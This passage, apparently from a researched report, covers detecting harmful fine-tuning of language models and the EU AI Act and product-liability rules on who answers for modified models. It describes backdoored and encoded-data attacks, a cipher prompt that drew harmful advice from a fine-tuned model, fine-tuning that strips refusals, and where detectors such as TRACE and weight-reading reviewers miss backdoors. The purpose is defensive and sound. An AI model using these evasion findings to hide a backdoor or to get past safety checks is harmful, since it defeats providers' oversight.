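Egler and colleagues published one sample report for each job. The Alpaca model scored 2, HelpSteer 3, Kashmiri 4, and the protein and teaching-code models 6 each. The protein model answered questions about biological weapons that the original model refused, as long as the questions looked like protein analysis. The teaching-code model wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests, without a warning. The Kashmiri model no longer refused some dangerous requests in Kashmiri, although its answers were mostly gibberish.

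The sample report on the number-sequence attack also gave a score of 6. In that audit, the attacked model complied with 4.3% of the ordinary HEx-PHI requests, compared with 5.3% for the original model. The protein model complied with 7.3%. On this evidence, a provider would have more reason to worry about the honest customer's protein model than about the attacker's model.

Egler and colleagues write that a provider must not disrupt legitimate users, except those who unintentionally make a model harmful. By that rule, a provider could block the protein model. But the trial labels the job harmless, so it would count the block as a false positive. The false positive rate therefore combines two errors, calling a safe model unsafe and treating an honest customer as an attacker.

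If the aim is to catch attackers, flagging the protein job is an error, and banning the customer would be a much worse one. The customer wasn't trying to misuse anything, and the flag takes up time that a reviewer could have spent on a real attack.

If the aim is to prevent accidents, the same flag is a success. The customer presumably doesn't want a model that helps with biological weapons and may have had no idea that it would. But blocking the model leaves the customer without a fine-tuned model, so the provider also needs to explain what went wrong and help fix it, perhaps by adding refusals written in the style of the protein data. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the question of blame, since their defence tries to limit the influence of harmful examples during training, regardless of who put them there.

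A provider could ask the agent for two scores, one for how much less safe the model has become and one for how strongly the job suggests an attack. A high first score would be enough to hold back the model, but a ban would also require a high second score. In its reports on the Alpaca and Kashmiri jobs, the agent already noted that it found no sign of an intentional attack, but a single risk score doesn't preserve this. Egler and colleagues did not test a second score, so its accuracy is unknown.

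One possible clue to intent is whether the model misbehaves only under particular conditions. In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish hidden triggers from a general drift away from safe behaviour, but note that one attack can cause both. A secret phrase that switches off refusals is hard to explain as an accident. But the protein model's failures were also conditional, appearing when a request resembled its training data, so a provider relying on this clue could mistake an honest specialist for an attacker.

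The first score also needs a fair comparison with the original model because, as Egler and colleagues acknowledge, a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a model that nobody has attacked. In one audit, the agent used a simple letter-substitution code to ask the Alpaca model for ways to destroy property, and the model gave a list. The original model had decoded the same request and refused, so this was probably a real loss of safety. In the sample report, the Alpaca model also complied with 7.3% of the ordinary requests and the original with 5.3%, but that difference is only about six answers and could easily be chance.

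### Looking for harmful training in the weights

A provider can also compare the model's internals before and after training. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) gives both versions the same 10 to 30 prompts and compares their activations. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features, helps remove differences that come mainly from writing style. The size of the remaining difference is the job's score.

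Parekh measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the training data was harmful medical advice. But the harmless comparisons used a legal persona and random tokens, which poorly represent the variety of data that customers bring. Parekh also inferred a false positive rate below 2.5% from the threshold's position relative to the clean scores, without counting false alarms on a varied set of harmless jobs.

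CANARY did much worse in a later comparison in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.73 on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One likely reason is that the comparison mostly used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. Parekh had already found that LoRA lowered CANARY's AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

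Bao and colleagues propose a method called TRACE, which reads only the weights. The provider first trains copies of the original model on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks. It averages the changes in the weights to get a typical harmful change, c, and a typical non-harmful change, n. For a customer's job with weight change w, TRACE finds the non-negative numbers a and b that bring ac + bn as close as possible to w. The score is

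s = a / (a + b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.25. In tests on four models, the score rose steadily as the harmful share of the data increased, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data is harmful.

TRACE had an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 in the four main comparisons. In one of them, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, one model with harmful answers and the other with refusals, and TRACE separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99. That would help an honest customer whose file contains many harmful requests because they followed a provider's advice to add refusals.

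The method failed on backdoors, with an AUROC of 0.232, meaning backdoored jobs usually looked less harmful than clean ones. Adding examples of the same kind of backdoor to the reference models raised this to 0.721. A provider would therefore need to know roughly which attack to expect, and even then the method would make many mistakes.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee good results at the very low false positive rates that a provider needs. Two of the tool sets that Egler and colleagues tested had the same AUROC, 0.849. With no false positives allowed, one detected 18.1% of attacks and the other 1.9%.

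### Comparing the change with what the customer asked for

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured false positives on many more harmless models. In its scenario, a team receives a fine-tuned model from a supplier and has a short brief saying what the training should have changed. A script turns the change in weights into a one-page list of the words it affects most. A language model then reads the list and the brief and looks for any security-relevant change that the brief doesn't cover.

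The backdoor made the model write code that sent its web requests to the wrong address. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false positive rate of 2.2%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 4.5%. The clean models were all small coding models trained in much the same way, though each had its own training data and random seed.

When the brief listed the change of address as requested by the team, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47. The same change can be an attack or a requested feature, and the reviewer uses the brief to tell which. This works because the team wants to find the backdoor and has an accurate brief. On a fine-tuning service, the customer would have to supply the brief, and an attacker could describe the harmful change as an ordinary part of the product.

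The method found none of 48 backdoors planted with LoRA. A simpler check ran both versions of the model on six example tasks and listed the words that the new version had become more likely to use. With that list, the same reviewer found 41 of those 48 backdoors and 46 of the original 47. Bulut did not test an adaptive attacker.

Any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning will also pick up changes the customer wanted. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for tasks on which the fine-tuned model's choice of words has shifted, then searches its answers for biased content. It can wrongly flag words the model learned from legitimate training, because an auditor who doesn't know the training tasks can't tell them from biased content. A provider has the training file, so it should be able to rule out some of these false alarms.

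### Translating hidden training data

Human reviewers can't read training data in which the harmful content is encoded. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method for finding readable prompts that approximate the effect of training on a dataset. For two open-weight models trained on encoded harmful examples, SALVE recovered prompts that described the harmful behaviour, often explicitly. A provider could flag such a prompt without decoding the data.

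Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, get a description of a fine-tuned model's behaviour from the model itself. They trained hundreds of models to have known habits, then trained one small add-on that makes such models report their habits when asked. They attached it to nine new models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code. In each test, the reports were summarised into five guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an AI judge counted the test as a success if any guess was right. The method succeeded in 57.8% of tests, and at least once for seven of the nine models.

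That figure is close to the auditing agent's 56.2%, but the two aren't comparable because this test put no limit on false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the add-on often makes a model report habits it doesn't have. A provider could use these reports as leads for an auditor to check, but shouldn't block a customer because of them. The add-on takes a lot of training to build, but can then be used on many fine-tuned versions of the same model with little extra compute.

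### Checking prompts instead of blocking the job

If the evidence about a job is weak, a provider could release the model and watch for suspicious requests. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor that detects activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most. In tests, it flagged between 93% and 100% of prompts that used a backdoor the first time each appeared, and fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts.

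This method has its own base-rate problem, because it makes a decision about every prompt. If a customer's product handles a million prompts a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, it produces 5,000 false alarms a day. But refusing one answer harms an honest customer much less than losing the whole model, so a provider can tolerate a higher false positive rate for prompts than for jobs.

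## European Union rules on who answers for a modified model

Qi and colleagues asked in 2023 who would be liable if a customer's fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards. The EU's AI Act now answers part of that question. It puts most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", defined as whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model can also become a provider. Below, "legal provider" means anyone in this role.

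### The one-third rule

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider. The European Commission tried to clarify this in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission considers a modifier the legal provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

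The Commission's "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original amount and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

A modifier who becomes the legal provider has duties only for the modification. The modifier must document the changes and the new training data, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. For other models, none of the duties requires the modifier to check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

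The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU AI Act News* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of that summer's amendments to the Act, lists no change to the one-third rule. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

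### A typical job measured against the threshold

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens the model trains on. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose a customer fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens, which might be 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

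6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is 500,000 times below the threshold. If the customer didn't know the original compute, the fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² would apply, and the job would still be nearly 8,000 times too small. Mason Hayes & Curran, an Irish law firm, reports that an earlier draft set the threshold at around 3 × 10²¹, which is about 700 times the compute used in this job.

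Because 6 × N appears on both sides of the comparison, it cancels out. The customer exceeds the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which here means more than 5 trillion. The rule therefore depends on the amount of training data, regardless of its content. Ten harmful examples can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. Training on ten 500-token examples for five passes uses 25,000 tokens, which is one 200-millionth of the threshold.

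The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its compute criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Its motive for setting a high threshold is reasonable, since a low one would impose paperwork on thousands of companies whose fine-tuning does no harm. But the amount of compute used to modify a model is a very poor measure of how much safety the model loses.

Because the one-third rule is only "indicative", a regulator could argue that a tiny fine-tuning job that removes a model's refusals significantly changes the model's systemic risk, making the modifier a legal provider. The Commission's FAQ suggests otherwise, because it describes the one-third rule as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, a 2026 paper on the Act's definitions, notes continuing uncertainty about whether some modified models are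 regulated at all.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), propose keeping the compute threshold but adding a "consequence scan", a structured look at what could go wrong. If the scan found a major new risk, the modifier would legally become a provider, however little compute they had used. This would apply to fine-tuning a model on hate speech and to weight changes that disable its refusals.

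In principle, this scan would cover most deliberate attacks, but it could easily miss accidents. Hacker and Holweg expect well-curated industrial data to raise no major concerns, and a developer scanning Alpaca would probably find none either. To catch accidents, the scan would need to include a safety test before and after training, which they recommend elsewhere in the paper.

### Who modifies a model on a hosted service

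In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission writes that who modified the model must be decided case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor when the customer fine-tunes through an API. That factor would suggest that the company running the service is the one that modified the model.

If the original provider counts as the modifier, the one-third rule no longer matters. The Commission treats later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's existing duties would also cover the fine-tuned version. For a model with systemic risk, those duties include continuous risk assessment. A company like OpenAI would then have a legal as well as a commercial reason to test fine-tuned models. But the footnote is too brief to settle who counts as the modifier, and a customer who picks the data and sells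 the result under its own name has clearly done some of the modifying.

### What a developer below the threshold still owes

When a modification is too small to make the modifier a legal provider, the Act and the guidelines don't specify who must ensure that the modified model complies. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) takes this to mean that the original provider remains responsible, except possibly when the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the original provider may not know about the change, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report it.

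Orrick therefore recommends dealing with the problem by contract. The original provider can require customers to report their fine-tuning, allow audits, avoid certain modifications and cover any fines that result from their breaches. An honest company with a reputation and assets to lose will take these terms seriously, but someone using a false identity won't, and the provider will have trouble collecting money from them.

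Open-source licences give a model's provider less control over what others do with it. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a licence must let anyone modify the model freely, although the Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict use in areas of significant risk.

Separate rules apply to high-risk uses, which include many systems for employment, education and law enforcement. Under *Article 25* of the Act, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, a developer who turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one becomes its legal provider, regardless of how much compute the change takes. For example, a company would take on a provider's duties if it fine-tuned a chatbot to rank job applicants, but not if it fine-tuned the chatbot to recommend shoes.

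The July amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Once the duties apply, the developer will have to state how accurate the system is. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that if the developer retrains the system, this figure should describe the whole training procedure, because testing one version doesn't establish how accurate the next will be. Fraser and colleagues found large differences between training runs, which supports this reading.

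The amendments also help developers who want to test for lost safety. The original supplier must now tell the new legal provider about the system's known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give it technical access for testing. The supplier can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines in June 2026 on what counts as a substantial modification of a high-risk system.

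### The original provider and foreseeable misuse

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, including reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification that large will change the risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller ones. After the 2023 experiments, a company would struggle to claim that it hadn't foreseen cheap fine-tuning attacks.

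These providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account of how the EU expects companies to test and secure advanced models against foreseeable harms. The code's example precautions include training the model to refuse harmful requests and phasing in access, starting with registered API users, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Fine-tuning can undo the refusal training, and phased access gives a company time to find out how easily that happens before it releases the weights.

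The 70-billion-parameter model in the example took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, so its original provider would have none of these systemic-risk duties unless the Commission placed the model in that class anyway. If a customer then fine-tuned the model for an ordinary use, the general-purpose rules would not require either company to check whether it still refused harmful requests.

One newer rule requires safeguards for models of any size. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned companies from placing AI systems on the market unless they have reasonable measures to prevent the systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without consent. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it wouldn't apply to a text model that had started giving advice on fraud.

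### Who pays when someone is hurt

Breaking the Act can lead to a fine, but the main EU law on compensating people who are harmed is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, but as Hacker and Holweg explain, it applies only to death and injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Discrimination and defamation fall under each country's general law on civil wrongs (tort law).

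Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same here as in the AI Act, so that every new legal provider is also a new manufacturer. This works well with their own test, but if courts combined it with the one-third rule in the Commission's guidelines, almost nobody who fine-tunes a model, even to remove its refusals on purpose, would count as a manufacturer. Courts don't have to use that rule here, because the guidelines apply only to the AI Act.

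Hacker and Holweg would divide liability between the original provider and the modifier by running the same test on both models. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier would be liable. If the original model already produced it at a statistically significant rate, the original provider would be liable. If both contributed, an injured person could claim from either.

By this test, a developer whose model lost some of its refusals after fine-tuning on Alpaca would probably bear all the liability for harm that followed, even though the data was harmless. That seems too generous to the original provider. If a company advertises a model as suitable for fine-tuning and its refusals fail after ordinary fine-tuning, the fragility is arguably a defect in the original product, and testing the model's answers before fine-tuning won't reveal it.

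Hacker and Holweg also assume that the original provider no longer controls the modified model and has given customers adequate instructions. Neither assumption is certain to hold when the provider hosts the model. An injured person could argue that the modification stayed within the provider's control, and the directive denies manufacturers some defences when the defect comes from a substantial modification within their control. Manufacturers also can't contract out of liability (Product Law Perspective, 2026), so an indemnity from the customer may help the provider recover what it pays in damages but won't stop the injured person from suing.

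The comparison also requires access to the original model. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models for this purpose. Without one, a person injured in 2028 by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o may be unable to test the original, because OpenAI is retiring it in January 2027.

### Whether it matters that the customer did it on purpose

The customer's motive doesn't affect the one-third rule and has little effect on product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective and caused the harm. If a fine-tuned chatbot gives a student dangerous instructions and the student is injured, the developer can't avoid liability by showing that the loss of safety was an accident.

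Motive matters more in tort law, where an injured person usually has to prove fault. An honest developer can defend itself by showing it took reasonable care, for example by testing the model before and after training. Someone who deliberately removed the model's refusals has no such defence, and may also have committed a crime if they used the model for fraud.

The original provider may have a better excuse for missing a deliberate attack than for missing accidental safety loss, because an attacker hides what they are doing. Accidental loss involves no deception, and a provider that knows about it can warn every customer. Still, an attack doesn't automatically clear the provider. Hacker and Holweg note that liability can extend to a failure to guard against foreseeable alteration and misuse.

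A company that learns of a harm can also be obliged to act. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to act once it learned that its search suggestions were defaming someone. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to language models. A provider would then be in a weak legal position if it released a customer's model after its own safety test showed that the model no longer refused harmful requests.

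### Placing the duty on the provider or the developer

Economists and lawyers often argue that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Hacker and Holweg use this principle to defend duties on the companies that make general-purpose models, since one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand acting separately. The principle applies even more strongly to a hosted service, because the provider can run one set of safety tests on every fine-tuning job, while a small customer may not know that harmless data can make a model less safe. An attacker will also ignore any duty to test their own model, so only a duty on the provider can help prevent the harm.

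The developer chooses the data, knows who will use the product and can test it under realistic conditions. If the provider had to pay for every failure, developers would have less reason to choose data carefully and test the product, and providers would have more reason to inspect confidential data, reject unusual jobs or stop offering fine-tuning. With open-weight models, the original provider usually doesn't know about the fine-tuning.

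Hacker and Holweg propose that the original provider test the base model and document its known risks, and that the developer repeat the tests on the modified model and add others that suit the product. Small companies could use simpler procedures and templates but would remain fully liable.

That arrangement makes sense for a developer who downloads the weights. On a hosted service, the provider should run the repeat tests too, because it can withhold an unsafe model from an attacker. It should also give the results to the customer, who needs them to make an informed decision about releasing the product. A company that publishes its weights has to act earlier, by measuring how little fine-tuning removes the model's refusals and telling developers before they build on it.
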